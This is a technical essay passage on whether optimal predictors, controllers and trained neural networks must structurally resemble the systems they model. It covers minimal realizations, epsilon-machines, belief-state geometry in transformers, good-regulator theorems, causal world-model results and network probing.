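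Consider a cart on a rail. Every second its position $p$ increases by its speed $v$, and a motor changes the speed by $u$. The observer sees only the position. One model stores $p$ and $v$. Another stores $p$ and $q$, the position that the cart will have one second later, and updates them by these rules:

$$p_{t+1}=q_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=2q_t-p_t+u_t$$

Both models predict the same positions for the same pushes, and neither could do so with only one number. The second model has no variable for speed, but subtracting $p$ from $q$ gives it.

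Kalman proved that for any two linear models of the same behaviour with the fewest possible variables, an invertible matrix $T$ converts the variables of one into those of the other, and turns $A$, $B$ and $C$ into $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$. Behaviour therefore determines less about these models than it does about automata, where only the names of the states could vary. The cart's behaviour gives no reason to use speed as a variable rather than $q$, or rather than three times the position minus twice the speed.

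Kalman also showed that the smallest model leaves out any part of the system that inputs can't affect or that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a hidden dial on the cart adds up all the positions the cart has passed through, but nothing depends on the dial. Then no output shows it. Suppose also that the observer's reading is the sum of the positions of two carts, but the second cart stands still at zero. The reading would change if that cart moved, but no input can move it. Both the dial and the second cart are real, but no experiment with inputs and outputs will detect either of them if the system starts from rest.

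### A source with two states

The lamp's mechanisms all had at least as many states as the smallest perfect predictor, and we could turn each of them into that predictor by merging states. This is true of machines without randomness in general. It can fail badly for a random source, even one as simple as this:

| In state | It emits | And goes to | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | ½ |
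| A | 1 | B | ½ |
| B | 1 | B | ½ |
| B | 0 | A | ½ |

*Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) analyses a family of sources that includes this one with the 0s and 1s swapped.

Only B can emit a 0, and it then goes to A, so an observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the source is in A. The next 1 leaves the observer in doubt, because it could have come with a move to B or without one. To keep track of the odds, start with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. At each 1, half of A's weight stays and half moves to B. Half of B's weight stays, and the other half drops out because it belongs to the case in which a 0 appeared. After $n$ ones the weights $a_n$ and $b_n$ therefore follow the rules

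$$a_{n+1}=\tfrac12a_n,\qquad b_{n+1}=\tfrac12a_n+\tfrac12b_n$$

The chance that the source is in B is B's share of the total weight, and the chance of a 0 next is half of that:

| Ones since the last 0 | Weight on A | Weight on B | Chance of B | Chance of a 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| 2 | ¼ | ²⁄₄ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 3 | ⅛ | ³⁄₈ | ¾ | ⅜ |

If we multiply the weights by $2^n$, A's is always 1 and B's goes up by 1 each time. In general, then,

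$$P(\text{B})=\frac{n}{n+1},\qquad P(0\text{ next})=\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

The chance of a 0 is different for every count $n$ since the last event, so each count is a separate predictive state, and there are infinitely many. Marzen and Crutchfield prove that a predictor needs only this count.

The best predictor of this source therefore needs a counter with no upper limit, even though the source has only two states, neither of which records how long ago the last 0 appeared. No homomorphism connects the two machines in either direction, because the source can be in A or B when the count is 2, and the count can be any number when the source is in A. So even a perfect predictor's states need not correspond to those of the system it predicts.

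Instead of counting, the predictor could store the chance $b$ that the source is in B, set it to 0 after each 0, and replace it with $1/(2-b)$ after each 1. A run of 1s after a 0 then takes $b$ from 0 to ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, so this predictor makes the same distinctions as one that counts, but by different steps.

A second box could actually count. It would keep track of $n$, emit a 0 with probability $n/(2(n+1))$, and reset $n$ to zero after each 0. Its output would have exactly the same statistics as the two-state source's, so no amount of output would show which box we have, and the smallest perfect predictor would be the same for both. That predictor's states match the counting box's states perfectly and the two-state source's not at all.

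*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that an infinity of predictive states is typical when a source's output doesn't determine which state it moves to. The source is always in a definite state, but an observer has to infer which one from incomplete evidence, and there can be far more ways to be uncertain about the state than there are states.

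Each predictive state corresponds to particular probabilities for A and B, so someone who already knew the source's design could translate the predictor's states into probabilities about the source's internal state. But no one could work out the design from the predictor alone.

### Many worlds behind one interface

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study the same problem for systems that respond to actions. They want to build simulated worlds in which developers can test AI agents before release. A simulation only needs to give each outcome the right probability for each sequence of actions. They call this relation between actions and outcomes the *interface*, and many different world models can produce the same interface.

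Suppose a robot deals cards from a shuffled deck, sees only whether each is red or black, and can reshuffle the whole deck at any time. The deck can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, but to predict the colours as well as possible, the robot needs only to know how many red and how many black cards it has dealt since the last shuffle. These two counts have 27 × 27 = 729 possible combinations, and they summarise what the robot has seen rather than the order of the deck.

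The obvious way to shrink a world model is to merge states that behave alike. Rosas and colleagues show that merging sometimes can't shrink either of two models of the same interface, even though the models are not relabellings of each other. The two-state source and the counting box are such a pair. States A and B of the source behave differently, and so do any two counts in the box, so neither model has states that can be merged.

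To get past this obstacle, Rosas and colleagues allow negative "probabilities". The weights on a model's states must still add up to 1, but some can be below zero. Linear algebra can then reduce any finite model to the smallest possible number of states. But nobody can run the result as a world that moves from one state to another, because no event can have a probability of −0.1. According to the economy argument, the shortest description should be the closest to the real process, but here the most economical model may be one that could not be a mechanism.

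Uniqueness returns if we consider only *predictive* models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the past provides. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states in any such model leads to the same smallest machine. Two agents that predict the same experiences perfectly could therefore explain them in completely different ways, and their models would still reduce to the same distinctions. The theorem guarantees that ideal observers agree with each other, but not that their models match the world they observe.

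### Beliefs inside transformers

An observer's odds on the hidden states of a source are called a *belief state*. For a source with two hidden states, each belief is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". For a source with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If the row of numbers $\eta$ gives the current odds, and the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of each move together with the output $x$, then the odds after seeing $x$ are

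$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new odds add up to 1. The calculation with weights on A and B was an example of this rule.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers they had trained only to predict the next symbol. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer to the correct beliefs. When plotted, the map's outputs closely resembled the fractal.

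A linear fit to 64 numbers might find patterns that are not there, so the researchers ran several checks. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fit improved during training as the loss fell.

They also used a source like the box that tosses two coins and then compares them. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three digits begins can have 36 different beliefs about the source, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The network represented the full arrangement of these beliefs across all its layers together, but not in any single layer. The distances between its representations closely followed the distances between the beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the differences in next-digit odds much less well (0.31).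 So a network trained to predict the next digit kept distinctions that matter only for later digits, as one would expect from the theory of predictive states.

The theory doesn't explain everything about this result. It applies most directly to networks that carry a fixed memory forward, whereas a transformer can consult its whole input again at every step. It also requires only that the information be present in some form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights a person chose by hand, which solves the coin task perfectly without a linear picture of the beliefs. The linear picture is therefore a discovery about what training tends to produce, and accuracy alone doesn't force it. They also did not show that the network updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above, so this is no evidence of a step match. (A linear fit allows about the same freedom as Kalman's change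 of coordinates, so it can't show which variables the network uses, either.)

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, went on to study sources that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can produce. One of these, which they call the Bloch Walk, emits four symbols, and a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, could produce it. The ideal beliefs about that qubit are points in a disc, so two numbers specify each one.

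Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, an older type that carries a memory forward, and found that all of them essentially reproduced the disc. In transformers and one recurrent type, the similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the theoretical ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, compared with between 0.42 and 0.56 for beliefs from a conventional model that looks back three symbols. The networks also matched the beliefs for a third source, the Moon process, which even a finite quantum memory couldn't produce.

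These networks ran on ordinary computers and contained nothing physically quantum. The odds of every possible future of the Bloch Walk can be calculated by linear rules from a point in a disc, and the networks had found numbers that serve the same purpose as that point. The disc inside a network is a compact description of the source's behaviour. It is not evidence of a qubit inside the source, because an ordinary computer can also produce the training sequences. The networks were compared with only one conventional model, so how well they would match others remains open.

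### Predictors that are too large or not quite right

The strictest theorems are about predictors that are both perfect and as small as possible. Real predictors are neither, and imperfection has different effects from excess size.

Having more states than necessary does little harm. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that each state of any perfect predictor falls entirely within one predictive state, again ignoring pasts of zero probability. We can therefore always recover the predictive states by merging the predictor's states. But we can't infer anything about the system from the predictor's extra distinctions. A nine-state predictor of the lamp might contain the nine-state counter's long cycle even if the box contains a tape loop.

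Being imperfect matters more. For the two-state source, suppose that a predictor looks back only a fixed number of outputs and makes the best possible use of them:

| Outputs it looks back | States it needs | Average loss per output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8113 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6887 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6800 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6784 bits |
| No limit | Infinitely many | 0.6779 bits |

A predictor with four states comes within 0.0006 bits of perfection, so almost all of the infinite counter's states provide only an improvement that few experiments would detect. The two-state predictor has as many states as the source, but its states are "the last output was 0" and "the last output was 1". These don't correspond to A and B, because after a 1 the source is still in A a third of the time.

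A weaker guarantee does survive. Suppose that two predictive states occur with frequencies $p$ and $q$, and that the chance of some next output differs between them by $\delta$. It follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that a predictor that makes the same forecast in both must lose at least

$$\frac{2}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{pq}{p+q}\,\delta^2$$

bits per output more than the best predictor. In the two-state source, counts of 0 and 1 each occur a quarter of the time, and the chance of a 0 next differs by ¼. Confusing them costs at least 0.022 bits, so any predictor closer to the minimum than that must tell them apart. For counts of 5 and 6 the bound is only about 7 millionths of a bit. Good but imperfect prediction thus fixes the distinctions that are common and make a large difference to the next output, and it leaves the others open. Shalizi and Crutchfield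 noted that there must be a best possible trade-off between accuracy and size for each process, but they left its general shape as an open problem.

Experiments on imperfect networks mostly fit this picture. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. A linear map recovered the ideal beliefs from the networks more accurately as their predictions improved. But when he continued one run to 100 million steps, the error in the recovered beliefs started to rise, then appeared to level off. A transformer of finite size can't represent these beliefs exactly, so the network may have been converging on a nearby approximation and passed close to the ideal on the way. Farrugia-Roberts describes the evidence as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether better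 beliefs caused the better predictions.

Large language models are an extreme case of oversized predictors. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 20,000-letter sequences from 40 sources with hidden states. The models received no extra training, so they had to work out each source from its letters. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs from the models' internal activity with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

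The models' forecasts were less impressive, and those of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the previous three to five letters. Yet in most cases Balcells and colleagues could extract better forecasts from the models' intermediate layers than the models produced. A predictor can evidently contain more of the predictive structure than its accuracy suggests, so low accuracy is also an unreliable guide to what is inside it.

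To test whether the models used these beliefs, Balcells and colleagues replaced them at the last ten positions with beliefs from a different sequence. The forecasts shifted to fit the new beliefs, while random beliefs didn't have this effect. But the shift might come from the part of a belief that determines the next letter, so it remains unclear whether the models also use the parts that matter only later. Balcells and colleagues had also chosen sources with little randomness that the models could predict well.

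Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) gets around this by adding a hidden variable that follows rules the researchers chose. They added it by adjusting a language model's internal activity while it wrote normal-looking text. Transformers trained on the text represented beliefs about the variable, but the ring the researchers were looking for was not visible in the directions in which the network's activity varied most. Someone who didn't already know about the variable could easily have missed the ring.

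## Controlling a system and meeting new conditions

Unlike a forecaster, a thermostat or a pilot has to act on a system as well as observe it, sometimes in conditions that nobody has recorded. Richard Kennaway remarked that anyone who interacts with a system needs a causal model of it, which suggests that control might require a model to resemble the system more closely than forecasting does. Several theorems bear on this question. The claim in the title of the oldest would settle it, but the proof does not support that claim.

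### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe control with three variables. The *system* $S$ is whatever the controller has to cope with, the *regulator* $R$ is what the controller does about it, and the *outcome* $Z$ depends on both. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, $S$ includes the bird's flight, $R$ is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

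$$H(Z)=\sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{1}{p(z)}$$

This is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally common.

Suppose a caretaker controls the temperature of a hall. Half of all days are frosty, a quarter are mild and a quarter are hot, and the hall ends up at these temperatures:

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Air conditioner | Furnace with a jammed dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
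| Frosty | 20° | 10° | 10° | 45° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 20° | 45° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° | 45° |

The proof starts with a lemma that a best regulator always produces the same outcome whenever the system is in a given state. Suppose the caretaker keeps the hall at 20° on every mild and hot day, but on frosty days tosses a coin to choose between the heater and nothing. The hall is then at 20° on 75% of days and at 10° on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Using the heater on 60% of frosty days lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, and always using it lowers it to zero. Making the more common of two outcomes more frequent at the expense of the other always lowers the entropy, so a caretaker who chooses between outcomes at random can always improve.

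On mild days the caretaker can still toss a coin between doing nothing and running the air conditioner, because both give 20°. Conant and Ashby regard this kind of randomness as unnecessary complexity. Once the caretaker drops it, each kind of weather leads to exactly one action:

$$R=h(S)$$

So the theorem is that the simplest best regulator's action is a function of the system's state, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators can be just as successful without being functions of the state, so the word "every" in the title is wrong. The function $h$ can also be almost anything. A caretaker who uses the heater on frosty days and the air conditioner on all others treats mild and hot weather alike. One who runs the furnace every day ignores the weather completely, but this also gives zero entropy, and the action is still a function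 of the weather.

The furnace also makes the hall unbearable, but the entropy is still low because low entropy requires only a steady temperature. Thobani raises both problems in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, though he allows that Conant and Ashby may have thought holding an outcome steady was the hard part and choosing its value was a separate matter.

The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer or remember anything. And $h$ pairs states with actions but doesn't describe how one state leads to the next. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must build models of its environment to regulate its owner's survival. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because a caretaker who follows a three-line chart on the wall already meets the theorem's conditions.

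### What a regulator must remember

In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, published a fix for the first of these gaps. In his version, the regulator receives some data $X$, which may leave the system's state uncertain. It keeps a memory $M$ of the data and loses the rest before it receives a second input, $Y$, which determines which of many possible tasks it must do. It has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone, to maximize its expected score rather than keep the outcome as steady as possible.

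For example, a caretaker looks at the barometer and the sky each morning and writes a note. In the afternoon a plumber quotes a price for draining the hall's pipes, and the caretaker has to decide from the note whether to accept. A frost will do £100 of damage if the pipes aren't drained, so draining is worth it if the percentage chance of frost is higher than the price in pounds. If the plumber always charges £50, the note needs to record only whether the chance is above 50%. But if the price can be anything up to £100, the note needs to record the chance itself, because a quote of £35 is worth accepting when the chance is 40% but not when it is 30%. Two mornings with the same chance of frost can share a note, even if the sky looked different.

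Wentworth's result generalises this. It assumes that the tasks are varied enough for any two different sets of odds on the system's state to call for different actions in at least one task. If the regulator then does as well as possible while storing as little as possible,

$$M(x)=M(x')\iff P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x')$$

The regulator's memory states therefore correspond one-to-one with the possible sets of probabilities for the system's state. A regulator that stores more than it needs will have more than one memory state for some sets of probabilities, but it must still use different memory states for different sets.

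This is a real requirement, much like the one on the smallest perfect predictor. It arises because the tasks vary. If the plumber's price were fixed, the caretaker could forget nearly everything. The theorem doesn't specify how the memory encodes information. It also covers only a single observation of the system, so the caretaker's note needn't contain a rule for how today's weather leads to tomorrow's.

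### Models that come too cheaply

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering about change over time, the *internal model principle*. For example, once a device has cancelled a steady hum, its microphone picks up nothing, but the device must keep producing the opposite hum. Something inside it must therefore oscillate at the right frequency without a signal from the microphone.

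Thobani sets out a general version by Wonham that makes four assumptions: the state of the disturbance determines the states of the controller and of the thing it controls; the controller's full history reveals how the disturbance began; regulation eventually becomes perfect; and from then on the controller runs by itself. Different states of the disturbance therefore go with different states of the controller, and the two sequences of states advance together. This is a state match without merging, but only with the disturbance, not with everything the controller acts on.

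Thobani objects that such a match can exist where nobody would say there is a model. The length of a spring in a bicycle's suspension corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the wheel, and on ground that gradually levels off, the spring meets all four assumptions. But the ground is simply pushing the spring, and a rider could not use the spring away from the road to find out where the next bump is.

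Thobani also has an example that meets a stricter condition, that the controller keep in step without continuous contact. Waves reach a beach at regular intervals, alternately high and low. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws a rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The rock's position and the clock's count together determine the height of the current wave, because even counts correspond to high waves if the rock is on the beach and to low waves if it is on the seabed. If we group the rock's states by the wave height they correspond to, the groups alternate in step with the waves.

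Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that some agent can use to guide its behaviour. That seems right, and it limits the objection. A predictor's states affect the probabilities it gives, so the results about perfect predictors rely on a grouping that plays a part in the forecasts. A person could forecast the waves by reading the rock's clock and checking whether the count was even, but the forecaster would then be the person and the rock together. The objection is much stronger against inferring from a mapping alone that a controller, or a brain, contains a model.

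Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that some models are trivial and give the observer an explicit role. For example, a thermostat might control a heater that warms a room by one degree a minute when on, and the room might cool at the same rate when the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 21° and on when it falls to 19°. Each minute with the heater on therefore begins at 19° or 20°, and each minute with it off begins at 20° or 21°. An observer can interpret the thermostat's "on" state as a belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and its "off" state as a belief that the room is at 20° or 21°.

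These attributed beliefs change as they should. If the temperature starts at 19° or 20°, a minute of heating raises it to 20° or 21°. If the reading is then 21°, the thermostat switches off, and the belief attached to "off" includes 21°. If the reading is 20°, the thermostat stays on, and the belief attached to "on" includes 20°. That belief also includes 19°, which is allowed because the definition permits a regulator to lose information.

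Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to any regulator that can keep things within acceptable limits indefinitely from some starting point. The regulator doesn't have to be simple or see the whole environment, although the proof covers only systems without randomness. They also prove the converse, that a regulator is successful if an observer can attribute such beliefs to it.

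The theorem covers every successful regulator because its requirements are weak. It applies even to a doorstop, which keeps a door open and has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. It also applies to a detective who rules out suspects one by one and whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues say that interpreting a system as having beliefs depends on the observer as much as on the system. That interpretation seems to be of little use for a doorstop.

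### Watching and intervening

None of these theorems covers what happens when somebody changes the system itself. For example, two boxes might each have a left lamp and a right lamp. In the left-led box, a fair coin sets the left lamp at every beat, and the right lamp copies it with a 10% error rate. In the right-led box, the coin sets the right lamp, and the left lamp copies it with the same error rate. In both boxes, each lamp is lit half the time and the lamps agree on 90% of beats, so nobody can tell from a record of the lights, however long, which box produced it. But if someone forces the left lamp on, the right lamp is lit 90% of the time in the left-led box and 50% in the right-led one.

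The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, shows that observations alone almost never determine everything about what interventions would do. "Almost never" means that if one picked a system's probabilities at random, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. For both Richer's pendulum clock at Cayenne and the generator whose state somebody changed mid-sequence, a predictor could be right about the undisturbed system and wrong about the disturbed one.

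A model that only observes a system can therefore predict it perfectly without having causal information. By the same reasoning, anything that performs well after every kind of intervention must have obtained that information somewhere.

### Good decisions after a change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a formal version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a single decision, such as a bet or a diagnosis, which does not affect its environment. Before the agent decides, someone changes the environment by forcing or shifting the value of one or more variables, or by choosing at random among such changes, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then decide well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The agent's *regret* is how far its average score falls short of the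 best possible. Richens and Everitt assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.

The boxes show how an agent's decisions can reveal causes. A bettor wins £1 for guessing correctly whether the right lamp is lit. An experimenter announces that with probability $q$ the right lamp will be forced off, and that otherwise the left lamp will be forced on. Let $p$ be the chance that the right lamp is lit when the left one is forced on. The chance of seeing the right lamp lit is then $(1-q)p$. An ideal bettor switches from "lit" to "dark" when this falls to ½, so the value of $q$ at the switch gives

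$$p=\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

For the left-led box, the bettor switches at about $q=0.44$, which gives $p=0.9$. For the right-led box, the two bets are equally good at $q=0$, which gives $p=0.5$. So anyone who watches the bets can work out which lamp leads. If the bettor's average winnings can fall short by up to £0.02, the switch may come slightly early or late, and the estimate of $p$ can be wrong by up to 2% of its value.

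Richens and Everitt prove that this works in almost all environments of the kind they consider. If the agent has zero regret after every change, its decisions determine the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect its score, including ones it never observes. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate version in which

$$\left|\hat P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\right|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

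Here $v_i$ is a variable's value, $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the values of its direct causes, and the hat marks the estimate. The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ for small $\delta$. Weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

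One kind of decision reveals a lot about the agent's model. But the theorem assumes that the agent can cope with interference in every variable that matters, which no real agent has ever had to do. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. Nayebi objects that the theorem assumes a limit on the agent's worst regret, and that a limit on its average regret would be a much weaker and more realistic assumption.

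### Goals with many steps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can keep looking at it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply that an agent that is good at long tasks cannot work this way. People use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean a table of estimates of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

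They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full current state and doesn't act at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that a robot on a slippery floor moves forward on 70% of its attempts. Somebody asks it to make ten attempts and lets it choose its target in advance, either "at most $k$ successes" or "more than $k$". The chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. A competent robot will therefore choose "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7". Its preference switches at 7, which suggests a success rate of about 70%. On a floor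 where it succeeded 60% of the time, it would switch at 6. By asking many such questions, someone can fill in the whole table from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.22 when $n$ is 10 and 0.02 when $n$ is 1,000. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even when its choices give no information about the probabilities.

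They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered tables were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bound has little application to unreliable agents with long goals. Under the bound, even a very unreliable agent would need an excellent model if its goals were long enough. But if an agent that looks only at the current state and the goal is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 100% on some sufficiently long goal. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 500 successive steps does less than 1% as well as possible overall, because the small faults multiply. The paper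 also points out that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong picture of parts of the world it never relies on.

They replace the general guarantee with a guarantee for single transitions. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on one transition, its choices can be used to estimate that transition's probability, with an error that shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. However, their procedure for certifying a transition checks the result against the true probability, so it works only where somebody already knows the environment.

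Nayebi keeps the general form but limits only the average regret, and allows agents that act partly at random. One part of the average error in the table then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and another is proportional to the regret. The agent's choices reveal what an action does to the next state. But Nayebi finds that, however skilled the agent is at these goals, its choices generally do not reveal which of two variables causes the other within the same step, and they do not reveal what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Richens and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their two theorems, that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than taking on new goals in a familiar one.

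The theorem's other large assumption is that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and the extended version requires only goals that offer a choice of two sub-goals. Nayebi cautions that recovering the hidden transitions requires extra assumptions, because different hidden workings can produce the same observable behaviour for every goal up to a given length. The two-state source and the counting box are an example. His theorems show that an agent with low regret in such cases must still have a memory that separates pasts with clearly different futures.

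### Which resemblance the theorems deliver

The results differ in what has to correspond to what:

| Result | What corresponds | Grade of resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Each state of the system goes with one action | Less than a state match |
| Wentworth | The memory pairs off with the odds on the system's state | States only, without transitions |
| Internal model principle | The controller's states keep step with the disturbance's | State match, possibly trivial |
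| Virgo and colleagues | Each state of the regulator goes with a set of environment states | State match with beliefs an observer attributes, possibly trivial |
| Richens and Everitt | The agent's decisions determine causal links and probabilities | The information for a state match, plus causal direction |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent's choices determine transition probabilities | The information for a state match |

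The last two rows are marked "information" because both recovery methods use only what the agent does. They would also work on an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history, just as Block's table of conversations could supply answers to a judge. Nothing in that table would have to move from state to state as the environment does, so there is no step match here either. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

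Richens and Everitt's result comes closest to what Kaplan and Craver ask of an explanation, because the recovered links are causal. But it covers only variables that affect the score and that someone can interfere with. For the caretaker these might be frost and burst pipes, and for someone who repairs clocks they might be individual wheels. An agent that must handle more kinds of intervention needs more detailed knowledge, just as a model did when X-ray pictures were added to a clock's record. Even an agent that coped with a fault in any wheel would need only the information in a diagram of the clock, and no theorem requires it to contain components that match the wheels one to one.

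### How far a forecast extends

Engineers face a milder version of the same problem when they use a model outside the range of the data they fitted it to. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026) argues that such a model will work only if its equations have the same mathematical form as the process that produced the data and the data determine its parameters uniquely. Rowan calls models that meet this condition mechanistic, because their terms stand for physical processes such as diffusion.

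Rowan compares four ways of modelling a simulated substance that spreads and reacts:

- An engineer writes down the correct equation and fits its unknown constants.
- A program picks a few terms from a list that includes the correct ones.
- A neural network takes the place of the equation, which a computer then solves as usual.
- A neural network goes directly from the inputs to the outputs, with no equation to solve.

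All four models fit their training data, but only the two that could express the correct equation predicted accurately for inputs well outside the range of that data. The network that skipped the equation did better on those inputs than the network that replaced the equation, so partial resemblance to the process did not help in this case.

Accuracy within the training range evidently didn't show which models had the right form. In the two successful methods, a person had used prior knowledge of physics to supply that form or a list containing it. Rowan therefore holds that modellers build in the ability to extrapolate, and that models can't learn it from any amount of data.

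He admits that he cannot prove this, and as a strict rule it seems too strong. He counts a model as generalising if its errors stay below a chosen limit in a chosen region, and a model of the wrong form can sometimes manage that. The time a pendulum takes to swing increases with the width of the swing, according to a formula with infinitely many terms. Suppose someone keeps only the first correction,

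$$T\approx T_0\left(1+c\,\theta^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle from the vertical and $T_0$ is the time for very small swings, and fits $c$ to precise timings of swings up to 10°. The result will be right to within half a percent at 60°. At 170° it will be badly wrong, giving about 1.5 times $T_0$ when the true figure is 2.4 (for a weight on a rigid rod). Having approximately the right form therefore extends a model's range without making it unlimited.

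A model can have exactly the right equation for a system without specifying the system's parts. The equation for dye spreading through still water also describes heat spreading along a metal bar. A model that uses it can predict accurately far beyond its data in both cases, although dye molecules drift through the water while the metal's electrons and vibrating atoms carry the heat.

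## What is found inside trained predictors

Researchers can also examine the inside of a trained predictor. They usually choose a network that predicts a system whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, so that they can say in advance what the network would contain if it resembled that system.

### Reading and editing a network

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. To test whether the activations encode a variable, such as a planet's speed, researchers record them for many inputs and train a separate model, a *probe*, to calculate the variable from them. The linear maps that recovered beliefs about hidden sources were probes. Most probes only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Researchers keep them this simple because a more powerful probe could calculate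 the variable from activations that merely preserve the input.

A good probe score shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To check, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different value, then see whether the network's output changes to match.

A further problem arises if the variable was already easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, therefore count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the same variable directly from the input data. By a theorem of Floris Takens, $2n+1$ successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a smooth system with $n$ variables, apart from a smooth distortion. A network that only stored recent measurements could therefore contain the system's whole state, much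 as the last four numbers from the mod-16 generator do, but it would not count as having learned a world model, because the state could be read just as simply from the input. The definition still requires less than a state match, because a network need only represent the current state of the world, not how one state leads to the next.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the condition on inputs into a measurement:

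$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

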